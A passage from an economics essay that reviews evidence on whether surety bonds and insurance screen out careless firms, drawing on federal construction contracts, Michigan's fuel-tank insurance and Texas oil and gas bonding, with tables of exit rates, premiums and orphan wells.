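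The performance score is the planned time or cost divided by the final time or cost, so a job planned for 100 days that takes 125 scores 0.8. Removing the bonds worsened the time score by 9 percent and the cost score by 4.2 percent. With the drop in the time score, a job planned for 100 days would take roughly 144 days instead of 131. Removing the official checks improved the time score by 7.2 percent and the cost score by 5.3 percent, apparently because the checks slowed firms down, especially where the contracting office was a poor one.

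The published version, *Supplier selection and contract enforcement* (Giuffrida and Rovigatti 2022), concentrates on the bonds. It reports that bonding improved outcomes by 10.5 percent for delays and 3.7 percent for extra costs. After subtracting the premiums, which the government pays through the contract price, Giuffrida and Rovigatti estimate that bonding saves about 4 percent of the federal construction budget and 16 percent for mid-size projects. The 2018 discussion paper credited sureties with selecting better contractors, but the published article offers only "suggestive evidence" that selection and monitoring both played a part.

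The result on cost holds up better than the one on delay. In the discussion paper, the cost effect kept its sign in every check that allowed for differences between contracting offices, though some estimates were imprecise. The delay effect shrank by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero when the comparison group was contracts under $100,000 instead of those over $150,000. It changed sign when Giuffrida and Rovigatti added the prices of cement and other materials, although they describe their results as robust. Neither effect appeared until they allowed for differences between contracting offices. Among contracts whose terms changed, losing the bond went with average delays about 74 days longer but average cost overruns about $68,000 smaller, which is in tension with the main result on cost.

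Contracts also cluster just below the threshold that applies, so somebody is shaping them to avoid the rules. Construction contracts between $35,000 and $150,000 also still carry some security, because the federal rule in *28.102-1 General* requires officials to choose at least two ways of protecting subcontractors' payments, such as a letter of credit. The experiment therefore mostly measures the effect of the performance bond.

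### Which firms the bonds had kept out

If sureties had been refusing bad contractors, the mix of winning firms should have changed once small jobs no longer needed a bond. Giuffrida and Rovigatti test this later in their 2018 paper by sorting construction firms that won work in the $100,000 to $150,000 band into three groups. Stayers won such contracts both before and after October 2010. Exiters won them before, but afterwards won nothing under $150,000. Entrants had never won a federal contract above $100,000 before October 2010 and won one in the band afterwards.

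| | Stayers | Entrants | Exiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 37 | 165 | 336 |
| Median employees | 41 | 18 | 12 |
| Limited liability companies | 16% | 21% | 10% |
| Average past score for time | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Average past score for cost | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The pool of firms did change. Because turnover is always high in this market, Giuffrida and Rovigatti repeated the analysis around two dates with no such change, in 2008 and 2012. Three times as many firms left after the real change as after the 2008 date, and nearly seven times as many as after the 2012 date. After the real change, 15 percent of entrants had previously won only smaller federal contracts, compared with 5 percent around the 2008 date and 10 percent around the 2012 date. Giuffrida and Rovigatti take this as a sign that sureties had been holding back weaker firms, which could now take larger jobs.

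That evidence is thin. Fifteen percent of 165 entrants is about 25 firms, compared with about 15 in each of the other two periods. The share of entrants that were limited liability companies, which bid more recklessly in the model, was 12 percent around 2008, 21 percent after the change and still 19 percent around 2012, so the increase may only reflect the growing popularity of that legal form. Firms that exited may have moved up to larger contracts, or lost work as the stimulus spending that followed the financial crisis ran out.

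For judging screening, the newcomers' records matter more than their number. Entrants' past scores were only two points lower than exiters' on both time and cost. Around 2012, with no change in the rules, entrants trailed exiters on cost by four points. It is also doubtful that these scores describe the firms at all, because Giuffrida and Rovigatti calculate past performance by averaging a government contracting office's earlier contracts. The newcomers' median workforce was larger than that of the firms that left, but the 25 or so that stepped up were new to federal jobs of this size. A surety that held back such firms would have been selecting for experience, which is a reasonable stand-in for competence but also shuts out every careful firm that is just starting.

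The study also does not isolate the effect of a surety's monitoring on firms' conduct. That would require comparing the same firms' performance with and without it, and the 37 firms that stayed are too few for a convincing comparison.

Finishing on time and within budget also doesn't show that a contractor is safe, since it may have done so by skipping scaffolding inspections. A performance bond pays out when a job is left unfinished, so a surety loses money over an injured worker only if the accident ruins the contractor. Sureties therefore have much less reason to learn which firms hurt people than which firms finish their work.

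### Contractors who cannot get a bond

Small contractors have long complained that bonding keeps them out however good their work is. The federal Small Business Administration (SBA) responds by covering part of a surety's losses on firms it would otherwise refuse. Thirty-one sureties were taking part in March 2025 (SBA 2025). The program covered contracts of up to $6.5 million in 2022, or $10 million for some federal work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *SBA Surety Bond Guarantee Program* (2022).

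At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Small Business' *Barriers to Small Business Participation* (2012), Representative Judy Chu said that only 1,000 of the 72,000 small construction firms under two years old had used the guarantee program in the previous year. Small businesses blamed the paperwork and a guarantee too low to interest sureties.

A bill before the House Committee on Small Business (2013) proposed to raise that guarantee from 70 to 90 percent of the surety's loss. On a $1 million loss, the surety's share would fall from $300,000 to $100,000. More small firms would get bonds, but sureties would have less reason to examine them. The scheme could help show whether sureties' ordinary standards identify the firms more likely to default. If firms that need the guarantee default no more often than firms of the same size and age bonded without it, the sureties were turning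 away good contractors.

Minority-owned and women-owned firms may face a higher barrier. GAO's *Small Business* (1995) found that those without bonds were usually not required to have them, and that the firms it surveyed rarely bid on work that needed bonding. The firms may have preferred private work, or they may have avoided public work because they expected to be refused a bond. *Playing It Safe or Playing Favorites* (2026), a law review article, presents what it calls the first empirical evidence that bonding keeps such firms out. It proposes that the government reconsider bonds on smaller projects, partly because contracting officers must already check that a contractor is responsible.

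Some obstacles to getting a bond are unrelated to how well a firm builds. For American Indian contractors, *The Impact of Surety Bonding on American Indian and Tribally Owned Contractors* points to tribes' sovereign immunity and to trust land, which the federal government holds for tribes or their members. Both make it harder for a surety to recover its money. Contractors based on reservations win a smaller share of federal construction contracts than their share of the population would suggest, while American Indian contractors living elsewhere win a larger one.

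Contractors that reputable sureties refuse can sometimes get bonds from disreputable ones. At the 2013 hearing, Mark McCallum, the head of NASBP, told the House Committee on Small Business that federal rules let individuals act as sureties by pledging their own assets. Only the contracting officer checked those assets, usually without training in how to value them, and the individual did not have to disclose criminal convictions or bankruptcies. Some of the bonds turned out to have no assets behind them, and unpaid suppliers bore the loss. NASBP's members sell bonds from regulated sureties that compete with these individuals, so they had an interest in closing this market. Still, McCallum's account shows that a surety's vetting of contractors is useful only if someone has vetted the surety.

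Queensland, Australia, instead made minimum financial requirements a condition of a builder's licence. It loosened those requirements and later tightened them again. A test of whether these requirements keep out careless builders would have to use defects per house rather than insolvencies, because a solvency rule could reduce insolvencies without making any builder more careful.

### Petrol stations and their tanks

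Insurers of underground fuel tanks had an easier risk to assess. Most leaks come from corrosion, which engineers understand well. Bare steel tanks rust but fibreglass ones do not, and a second wall contains leaks from the first. In 1988 the EPA required tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for leaks. Private insurance was scarce and expensive, and many petrol stations were small businesses, so many states set up public funds instead.

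The funds charged every owner the same fee, typically $100 per tank per year, regardless of the tank's age, material or history of leaks. Most of their money came from a tax on fuel. The funds therefore resembled the solvent depots' single-price insurance, but with a subsidy. They could refuse to pay owners who broke the technical rules, but they seldom did. William Foskett, an EPA official, explained: "Assured financing for cleanups is a higher goal than bringing non-compliers to justice."

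By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims and, from 1 July 1995, tank owners had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares leaks from 1990 to 2003 in these two states and in Indiana, whose fund had stayed solvent.

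Private insurers did charge for risk. These were three insurers' annual premiums in 1997 for a station with three tanks:

| Tanks installed | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, fibreglass, double-walled pipes | $1,350 | $825 | $1,320 |
| 1991, coated steel | $1,500 | $1,250 | $1,320 |
| 1985, bare steel, anti-corrosion equipment | $3,500 | $1,500 | $2,563 |
| 1975, bare steel, no such equipment | Refused | $3,800 | $5,610 |

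The differences in premiums were large enough to change what a sensible owner would do. At another insurer's 2004 rates, a double-walled tank cost about $2,600 to $3,000 more than a basic one but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value. An owner with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year sooner, while bringing the expense forward would cost roughly $2,700. The same insurer added 10 to 20 percent to the premium after a leak. It could set these prices from a tank's construction, age and leak history, without judging the owner's character.

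Leaks then fell faster in Michigan. Between 1990–94 and 1996–2003, the annual number of leaks per 100 sites, including sites that had closed, fell from 6.51 to 2.56 in Michigan and from 5.23 to 2.82 in Illinois. Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's, which amounts to some 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years and about $400 million less in clean-up costs.

The switch did not shrink the industry: between 1990 and 2003, the share of sites still in operation fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and by 57 points in Illinois. Yin and colleagues suggest that an extra $1,000 to $3,000 a year was too little to make owners close sound stations into which they had already sunk $100,000 or more. In both states, many owners closed their stations rather than pay for upgrades that federal rules required by the end of 1998.

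About half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout. Their leak rate fell from 8.08 to 3.51 per 100, while the rate in Illinois fell from 6.27 to 3.72. They cut the number of tanks per site by 16 percent, while the number in Illinois barely changed. They also kept the number of tanks more than 20 years old steady, while Illinois stations let their tanks age. These are changes in conduct, and the premiums gave stations a clear reason to make them.

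Yin and colleagues attribute the other half to sites that closed. As many sites closed in Michigan as in Illinois, but those in Michigan were leakier and closed sooner. This looks like screening, and it is the best evidence for the second condition in either industry.

The study does not compare stations of the same size, so some of the leakier sites may have closed because they were small. Michigan's closing sites were 1.7 times as leaky as those in Illinois before the switch and only 1.8 times as leaky after it. Regulators also inspect the ground when an owner removes a tank, so closing a site can itself reveal old leaks. And some of these stations would have had to close or upgrade by the 1998 deadline anyway, in which case the insurers only made them leave sooner.

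Privately insured owners might also have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, though they cannot rule it out. The fine for failing to report a suspected leak was $11,000 a day, a buyer of the property would normally test the soil, and an owner who hid a leak could lose coverage for the cleanup.

Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that neither fines nor technical rules work well for petrol stations, because small firms can escape a fine through bankruptcy and tend to ignore the rules. An annual insurance premium is harder to avoid, since the owner pays it before anything has leaked.

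Michigan is only one state, and it began with older tanks and more leaks than its neighbours, so it had more room to improve. Yin and colleagues called for the study to be repeated in the nine other states that closed their funds to new claims between 1996 and 2007. Because those states switched in different years, something peculiar to Michigan in 1995 could not explain a similar result there.

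## Size or carelessness: the Texas oil and gas bonding reform

The best evidence on the first condition, that careless firms are mostly the ones that could not pay for harm, comes from Texas. In 2001 the legislature voted to make every oil and gas operator post security for its wells, and the requirement took effect for different operators in different months over a year. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) compares operators who already had to comply with similar ones who did not yet have to. Among small firms, output fell and environmental outcomes improved substantially. Most of the lost output went to larger firms with better records.

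Small oil firms are likely to be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the damage they cause. Suppose each well earns $100,000 a year and has a 1 percent yearly chance of a leak that does $1 million of damage. A firm with one well can pay a tenth of the cost of a leak before it folds. A firm with 50 wells earns $5 million a year, enough to pay for five leaks, and it will almost never have more than five in a year. Boomhower argues in the *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* that large operators face more of the cost of their accidents because income from the wells that do not leak pays for the damage from those that do. This holds only if a well earns more than its expected damage, which is $10,000 a year in this example.

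Texas law also prevents owners from protecting an oil firm's assets by borrowing against them, as New York's taxi owners did. If a firm fails, the state's claim for clean-up costs ranks ahead of the claims of secured lenders.

### What operators had to post

Texas had a partial bonding requirement from September 1991, which left some operators without a bond. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, recorded the form of security each operator chose, including a "Good Guy" option. Senate Bill 310, which the legislature passed in June 2001, made the requirement universal.

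*Amending financial security requirements for oil and gas well operators* (House Research Organization, 2003) describes the choices under the new law. An operator could file a separate bond for each well, at $2 per foot of depth, or a blanket bond for all its wells. The blanket bond was $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more. Instead of a bond, an operator could file a letter of credit or a cash deposit of the same amount.

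For an operator whose wells are 3,000 feet deep, separate bonds require $6,000 of cover per well, so a blanket bond requires less cover in total from the fifth well on. Cover per well under the blanket bond rises and falls as the number of wells grows. An operator with 10 wells posts $2,500 for each, one with 99 posts about $505, one with 100 posts $2,500 again, and one with 500 posts $500.

Two other options let an operator avoid posting security. It could pay the state a nonrefundable yearly fee of 12.5 percent of the bond it would otherwise have needed, which came to $3,125 for a $25,000 bond. If bonds were not available at a reasonable price and the operator could show that it had complied with pollution rules, it could instead pay a flat $1,000 a year. This "good guy" provision, as legislators called it, was the only part of the law that directly rewarded a clean record.

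These sums were large for many Texas operators. Of the 8,235 that reported production between 1996 and early 2002, a fifth had revenue below about $27,000 a year in 2010 prices, and four-fifths had less than about $1.05 million. For an operator at the top of the smallest fifth, a $25,000 cash deposit would have taken roughly a year's revenue, and the $3,125 fee more than a tenth of it. A small firm that a surety refused could still stay open by paying the fee, but this was much more expensive than buying a bond.

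### Why the phase-in makes the comparison credible

Every Texas operator must renew its licence once a year, in a month that depends on when the firm first registered. Operators had to post the bond at their first renewal from March 2002 onwards, so one with a March renewal had to comply at once, while one with a February renewal had until February 2003. Operators could not delay the bond by filing early, because the commission applied the rule by assigned month.

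The month a firm happened to register in years earlier should have little to do with how careful or profitable it is. Boomhower compared firms across the twelve months. Average output ranged from about 33,000 barrels a year for October firms to 51,000 for February firms, and the average number of leases (parcels of land where an operator has the right to drill) ranged from 10 to 14. Differences of that size could easily arise by chance. There was also no jump in the number of firms due for renewal around March 2002, as there might have been if operators had been able to change their month.

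Comparing firms by renewal month helps separate the reform's effects from other events in 2002. A fall in the oil price, for example, would affect firms with February and March renewals alike. A simple before-and-after study would have had to assume that nothing else happened to the oil industry that year. The comparison is strongest for exit and output, which can be tied to each firm's renewal month. It is weaker for pollution, because accidents are too rare to compare firms that renewed in one month with those that renewed in the next.

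### Which firms left

The exit rate rose by 5.3 or 6.6 percentage points, from roughly 10 percent a year, in Boomhower's two main short-window estimates. Estimates with other time windows and trend lines ranged from 4.5 to 5.8 points.

He also compared Texas with Louisiana, which had a similar industry but no such reform. If a national shock had driven firms out of Texas in 2002, firms should have left Louisiana too. They did not, and the estimated effect relative to Louisiana was 7.5 points. This comparison is cruder because almost all Louisiana operators renew in January and the data are yearly, but it makes a coincidence unlikely.

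The effect was concentrated among small firms. The table splits Texas operators into fifths by annual output, counting gas as the equivalent amount of oil.

| Size group | Largest annual output in group (barrels) | Usual yearly exit rate | Extra exit under the bond (points) | Extra exit, measured against Louisiana (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 1,100 | 20.8% | 9.8 | 24.8 |
| Second | 3,550 | 15.8% | 10.9 | 13.7 |
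| Third | 10,420 | 9.0% | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| Fourth | 43,396 | 5.3% | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Largest fifth | 87 million | 4.3% | 1.4 | −2.7 |

The effect for the two largest groups is too small to distinguish from zero. The Louisiana figure for the smallest group is based on only 150 firms, so it deserves less weight than the 9.8.

Small firms were already the most likely to leave, though, and the bond's effect relative to existing exit rates was fairly even across the bottom four fifths of firms by size. It raised exit by about 47 percent in the smallest fifth and by 60 to 69 percent in the next three. The bond pushed out firms of all sizes below the top fifth, not only the tiniest. The largest number of these exits came in the smallest fifth, where most firms were already close to leaving.

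Some of these firms might have left soon anyway. Among operators already producing before 1997, between 6.7 and 9.2 percent left each year in the four years before the reform. The rate was 9.2 percent in the year from March 2001, 14.9 percent in the phase-in year and 5.5 percent in the year after that, and it never again rose above 5.8 percent. One would expect this pattern if the bond had made weak firms leave sooner, but rising oil prices after 2003 would also have produced it.

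Some of the apparent exits could also be firms that reopened under another name. The commission's records show that 1,175 of the 10,489 operators in the study had related ownership with at least one other operator. Boomhower merged related operators into 9,888 groups, counted a group as exiting only when its last member did, and got very similar results. The first two columns of percentages in the table come from the merged groups. This check misses owners whose link to the new company isn't in the commission's records.

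### Where the leases and the output went

Most wells still have an owner after the firm that ran them leaves, and the reform led to a burst of lease sales. In the phase-in year, 15.6 percent of the leases held by the smallest 60 percent of firms changed operator, compared with 9.0 percent in the surrounding years. The rate rose from 9.1 to 10.8 percent for the next 20 percent of firms and did not rise for the largest firms. These figures exclude transfers between related companies.

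Most of the sales came in the month of an operator's renewal or the two months before it, so operators were evidently selling to avoid the bond. Buyers especially wanted the good leases. Among high-quality leases held by the smallest three fifths of operators, the share changing hands rose from 3.9 to 12.8 percent.

The transfers probably made the wells safer, since the output went mostly to larger firms with better records. But Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that across the United States, low-revenue wells were especially likely to pass to firms with lower revenue, and that operators were less likely to plug wells that had changed hands.

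The smallest four-fifths of firms also produced about 5 percent less oil and gas once they were bonded. Output showed no measurable change at renewal in the same months of other years. For the smallest three-fifths, output fell by about 7 percent and was roughly flat before and after the drop. These figures combine leases that firms sold with wells that they shut down, and the data are too noisy to separate the two well. The Louisiana comparison adds little, since it shows a 7 percent fall with a margin of error running from a 17 percent fall to a 3 percent rise.

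Society may be better off without some of the lost output, as it may be without the least profitable of the solvent depots. Boomhower found that the decline came in high-cost production, where the social cost may have exceeded the benefit.

### Abandoned wells, violations and blowouts

Plugging a well means filling part of it with cement so that oil, gas and salt water cannot reach groundwater. An operator about to close has a strong incentive to skip this. Before the reform, firms leaving the industry abandoned about 8 unplugged wells for every 100 leases they operated, and afterwards about 2.5. The total fell from about 16 wells a month to about 3. Weighting firms by their number of leases, Boomhower found that the rate fell 65 percent for all firms and 76 percent for the smallest four-fifths.

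| Size group | Orphan wells per 100 leases among exiting firms, before March 2003 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 14.2 | 5.4 |
| Second | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| Third | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Largest fifth | 2.1 | 0.5 |

The dividing line is March 2003 because any firm that left after February 2003 had already been through a renewal under the new rule. The second- and third-smallest fifths show clear declines. The change for the smallest fifth falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the changes for the two largest fifths could be chance.

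The list of orphan wells dates from March 2014 and omits wells that the state had plugged by then, which could bias the result either way. The state had more time to plug the older orphans, which would make the count from before the reform too low. It also had bond money to plug the newer ones, which would make the count from after the reform too low. Boomhower saw no reason to think the state had favoured wells from either period. The reform did not end the problem in Texas, where the backlog has since reached a record of more than 11,000 wells, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026).

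Boomhower put the damage from one orphan well at about $119,900 in 2012 prices. At that figure, 13 fewer orphan wells a month would be worth about $19 million a year. But $109,000 of the damage is the risk to groundwater, a figure that depends on a survey asking Texans what they would pay to prevent contamination. Plugging the well accounts for $8,600. The estimate leaves out explosions, rusting equipment and the state's administrative costs, and Boomhower warned that it rests on many strong assumptions.

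Violations fell too. Boomhower counted cases in which the commission had shut down a lease for breaking its rules on water protection or on plugging idle wells. From June 1996 to June 2006, the rate per lease was 22 to 24 percent lower after the law passed than before, allowing for the existing trend. Those estimates are borderline statistically significant. The evidence is much stronger in a version that covers three years before and after the law and weights firms by their leases. It shows a fall of 25 percent overall and 33 percent among the smallest four-fifths of firms.

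No firm had to post a new bond until March 2002, but Boomhower dated the reform from June 2001 in case operators began cleaning up as soon as the law passed. Because he compares violations before and after that date, anything else that changed in Texas that summer could have affected the result. He went through every rule that the commission adopted in 2001 and 2002 and found mostly procedural changes, such as electronic filing of drilling permits. The contrast between large and small firms is better evidence. According to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of his article, violations by small drillers dropped noticeably after the law passed, while those by large drillers barely changed. A general change in how strictly the commission enforced its rules would probably have affected both.

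Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, usually during drilling) showed the largest improvement, but their decline is also the hardest to attribute to the bond. The number of blowouts per active drilling rig fell 69 percent after June 2001. The fall was 51 percent relative to Louisiana, so part of the decline seems to have had causes that Texas shared with its neighbour. Half of the blowout records have no drilling permit number, which makes them hard to match to operators, so Boomhower used statewide totals. It is not possible to tell from these totals whether small firms, which the bond put under pressure, were responsible for the improvement.

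### Did the reform pick out the careless firms?

The Texas evidence doesn't quite show whether firms with worse records left more often than firms of the same size with better ones, which is the test for screening. The closest evidence is in an earlier version of the study, in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower 2015). It compared the firms that left as the bond requirement took effect with those that stayed, using violations from the five years before the law passed. The firms that left had 42 percent more violations per well. They were also financially weaker. For 22.1 percent of them, against 9.5 percent of the firms that stayed, plugging every well would have cost more than two years' revenue. These differences are consistent with screening, but the comparison pools firms of all sizes. The smallest firms left most often and also abandoned the most wells per lease,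 so the firms that left could have had worse records even if exit depended on size alone.

The fall in orphan wells within the second and third fifths is harder to explain by size, since firms in each group have broadly similar output. The firms most likely to abandon wells may already have gone by March 2003. It is equally possible that bonded firms plugged wells they would otherwise have left, because a surety that pays the state can seek repayment from the owner.

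Boomhower's results give some evidence against a strong screening effect. Among the smallest four-fifths of firms, those that left during the phase-in year abandoned about 9.2 wells per 100 leases, compared with 8.6 for all those that left in the five years up to March 2003, including the phase-in year. So the firms that left when the bond requirement was phased in look much like those that left earlier. But the comparison is imprecise, and many of the firms that the bond pushed out sold their leases, which kept those wells off the orphan list however badly the sellers had run them.

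Exit also cannot explain much of the fall in violations. The firms that sold were so small that the extra sales in the phase-in year covered only about 1.6 percent of the state's leases. To explain a 25 percent drop, those leases would have had to account for about a quarter of all violations in Texas, some fifteen times their share. Departing operators also shut some wells without selling them, so the true share of leases is higher, but it would have to be many times higher to explain the drop. Most of the improvement must have come from operators that stayed, or from something other than the bond.

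The first condition holds in part. Poor firms abandoned the most wells per lease, and violations fell among small firms when they had to provide security. But the reform had no measurable effect on the largest firms, which held about 60 percent of the leases, so there is no sign that it removed any careless operators among them.

The missing comparison, between firms of the same size that left and that stayed, should be possible. Boomhower matched 99.6 percent of the violations since 1993 to the operators responsible, and the commission's files also record each operator's output and exit date. A researcher could take firms with similar output in 2000, group them by violations per lease before June 2001, and compare each group's exit rate in the phase-in year with its rate in an ordinary year.

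### The small producers' objection

Small producers argued that the rule was excluding careful firms, and in 2003 a House committee voted 5 to 1 for a bill to loosen it. According to the House Research Organization, the bill's supporters said that many small producers could not get bonds at a reasonable price and that prices had risen further since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The surety market did tighten across the country in 2001 and 2002, so Texas made bonds compulsory when they were unusually hard to get. Some of the exits that followed may have been due more to the surety market that year than to bonding in general.

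The good guy provision should have protected careful firms by letting operators with clean records pay a $1,000 fee instead of posting a bond. The bill's supporters said bureaucratic obstacles had kept all but a handful of applicants from using it. The commission first had to determine that bonds were not available at a reasonable price. The bill would have dropped that step, so a clean record would have been enough.

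If the supporters were right, the one part of the law based on conduct had little effect, and a careful small firm faced the same costs as a careless one unless its surety noticed the difference. A working exemption would have made the reform better at screening out careless operators, since the cost of the bond would have fallen mainly on firms with bad records. But the supporters offered no count of compliant firms that had closed. They also had an interest in cheaper rules, since the witnesses in favour included two associations of producers.

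Opponents replied that a fee in place of a bond would bring back the problem the legislature had just tackled. They said the payment could be less than $1,000, which would not cover a quarter of the cost of plugging one well. Landowners testified against the bill, and the commission was split, with two commissioners in favour and the chairman against.

Another part of the bill came closer to tying bond requirements to how careful an operator was. It would have let the Texas Railroad Commission demand a supplementary bond from operators with 200 or more wells if they had many idle wells, low production or a poor pollution record. The bill would also have replaced the three blanket bonds with six, starting at $15,000. The commission still lists the three original amounts.

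### A stricter rule in North Dakota

North Dakota raised its bonding requirement in 2012, during the shale boom, as part of a wider tightening of its oil rules. Montana, which shares several oil deposits with North Dakota, did not follow, and firms have drilled many wells near the border. *Effects of Stricter Environmental Regulations on Resource Development* (Lange and Redlinger 2018) compared drilling and production on the two sides before and after the change. Wells a few miles apart should have similar geology and face the same oil price, so a gap in drilling or production that opened after 2012 would suggest that the new rules had an effect.

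North Dakota's rule changes had no statistically detectable effect on the overall pace of drilling or production, but smaller operators cut their output and some left. This agrees with the evidence from Texas, where larger firms took over most of what small firms gave up. The North Dakota result is weaker evidence about the effect of bonds alone, because the state changed several rules at once and any of them might have led small operators to leave.

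Lange and Redlinger's study also cannot show whether the operators that left were the careless ones. They set out to measure whether the rules had slowed the industry, and they studied drilling, production and exit. They did not compare spills or violations between the operators that left and those that stayed, so their results could come from a rule that removed North Dakota's worst small operators or from one that removed small operators at random.

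## Bonds that are too small and wells that change hands

The Texas bond seems to have done some good even though it covered only a small part of the cost of plugging the wells. An operator with 99 wells had to post $50,000, enough at typical prices to plug two of them. Oil and gas bonds across the United States fall short in the same way, so the industry is a good place to test two more of the five conditions: that the amount is close to the likely harm, and that the owner cannot shed the obligation. Owners who shed it usually do so by selling the well.

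States have documented about 120,000 orphan wells, and another 300,000 to 800,000 undocumented ones probably exist, according to the economist Sarah Armitage on Resources Radio's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans with Sarah Armitage*. Part of the increase from the 57,000 Boyd reported comes from more thorough counting, because the 2021 federal infrastructure law paid states to plug orphan wells and they went looking for them. Texas has more than 11,000 orphan wells, and New Mexico has about 1,700. Research covered by Brown (2026), in *Despite new rules, New Mexico's orphaned oil and gas wells multiply*, found that potential orphans in New Mexico are accumulating faster than the state can clean up its backlog.

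### How a blanket bond thins out

Raimi, Krupnick, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Decommissioning Orphaned and Abandoned Oil and Gas Wells*, used records from up to 19,500 wells to estimate clean-up costs. The median was about $20,000 to plug a well and $76,000 to plug it and restore the surface, and a few wells cost more than $1 million. According to GAO's audit *Oil and Gas* (2019), the Bureau of Land Management held bonds averaging $2,122 per well on federal land in 2018, slightly less than the $2,207 average ten years earlier. GAO judged that 84 percent of the bonds it could link to wells were too small to pay for restoring all the wells they covered.

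The average is so low because most operators posted the legal minimum, which the government had not raised since the 1950s and 1960s, and because one bond could cover any number of wells. The table shows the old statewide minimum of $25,000 and the $500,000 that replaced it in 2024.

| Federal wells in the state | $25,000 bond, per well | Share of a $76,000 clean-up | $500,000 bond, per well | Share of a $76,000 clean-up |
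|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5,000 | 7% | $100,000 | 132% |
| 10 | $2,500 | 3% | $50,000 | 66% |
| 100 | $250 | 0.3% | $5,000 | 7% |
| 1,000 | $25 | 0.03% | $500 | 0.7% |

The new $500,000 minimum is twenty times the old one but still covers fewer than seven wells in full. The 2024 rule also raised the minimum for a single lease from $10,000 to $150,000 and abolished a $150,000 bond that had covered all of a company's federal wells nationwide. In June 2026 the Interior Department proposed lowering the requirements, according to World Oil's *DOI targets Biden-era oil and gas bonding rule in new proposal* (2026). The current minimum remains in force until the department finalises that proposal. Offshore, a separate 2024 rule bases extra security on a company's credit rating and the value of its oil reserves, so a careless company with a good rating posts nothing extra.

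An operator's conduct depends on what it would lose by abandoning its wells. Suppose a company has 20 worn-out wells that would cost $76,000 each to restore, or $1.52 million in all. Abandoning them saves the company $1,495,000 if its bond is $25,000, and $1,020,000 if its bond is $500,000. In both cases, the company will restore the wells only if it would otherwise lose something worth more than the saving, such as good wells elsewhere, its right to drill, or its reputation with lenders. A bond of $76,000 per well would remove the saving.

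Most operators evidently have something to lose besides their bonds. GAO found only 89 new orphaned wells on federal land between July 2017 and April 2019, when bonds were smallest. It also found that field offices expected up to $46 million in costs from orphaned wells and idle wells at risk of being orphaned.

### What a small bond can still select for

To get a $25,000 bond, a firm has to raise $25,000 or persuade a surety that it could repay that much. This rules out firms with almost no money or credit. In Texas that was enough to push out a good many operators, and firms that left afterwards abandoned far fewer wells. So a bond has some use even when it is much smaller than the cost of plugging a firm's wells. But it doesn't keep out firms that can raise $25,000 and still couldn't pay for the plugging.

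A small bond also gives the surety almost no way to reward careful operators with lower premiums. *Direct Testimony of Robert Arscott, Ph.D.* reports that a provider in New Mexico advertised premiums of 1 to 10 percent of the bond a year, depending on the operator's credit and operating risk. On a $25,000 bond covering 100 wells, the best operator would pay $250 a year and the worst $2,500, a difference of $22.50 a well. An operator that puts off a $76,000 clean-up saves $7,600 a year if its cost of capital is 10 percent, far more than the difference in premiums. With a separate $150,000 bond on each well, the same range of premiums would produce a difference of $13,500 a well, enough to outweigh the saving.

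Even a small bond burdens the smallest operators most. Arscott, an economic consultant who testified for independent oil producers, calculated the average bond per well for every operator with vertical wells on state and private land in New Mexico. The last column shows what these operators would have had to post under a 2025 proposal to raise bond amounts.

| Wells per operator | Operators | Average bond per well, existing rules | Average bond per well, 2025 proposal |
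|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | $39,117 | $150,000 |
| 2 to 10 | 130 | $27,836 | $101,163 |
| 11 to 50 | 94 | $10,653 | $63,899 |
| 51 to 100 | 32 | $5,120 | $51,145 |
| 101 to 500 | 43 | $3,092 | $51,965 |
| More than 500 | 16 | $900 | $38,402 |

Under the existing rules, an operator with one well had more than 40 times as much security per well as an operator with over 500 wells.

Ten companies out of more than 500 account for 75 percent of New Mexico's orphan wells, according to the producers' own brief, Independent Petroleum Association of New Mexico's *IPANM's Closing Argument and Proposed Findings and Conclusions* (2026). The state has about 1,700 orphan wells, so that is roughly 130 for each of the ten. A company with 130 active wells could cover them with a $250,000 blanket bond, or about $1,900 a well. Before 2018 the limit was $50,000, or less than $400 a well. Because the blanket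 bond is capped, the companies with the most wells had the least coverage per well. One company, Cano Petroleum, abandoned 323 wells. The state held $738,617 against estimated plugging costs of $23 million, about 3 percent, according to Shelton (2024), *Bonding and Reclamation Fund Changes*, a presentation by a senior state energy official.

Shelton's figures also include EOG Resources, a very large producer with 3,716 wells and $1.25 million in bonds, or $336 a well. EOG has a great deal to lose apart from its bond and Cano evidently did not, but bonds per well don't reflect that difference.

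### Where old wells go

Wells last longer than their owners' interest in them. Armitage and colleagues studied which wells change hands and what becomes of them, using operator histories from 1992 to 2023 for hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas, which together produce about 45 percent of US oil and gas.

About 10 percent of wells had a new operator on the records in a typical year. Excluding company reorganisations and mergers between large companies, 8 percent changed hands each year. At that rate, an average well is sold about once every 13 years, or about three times if it lasts four decades.

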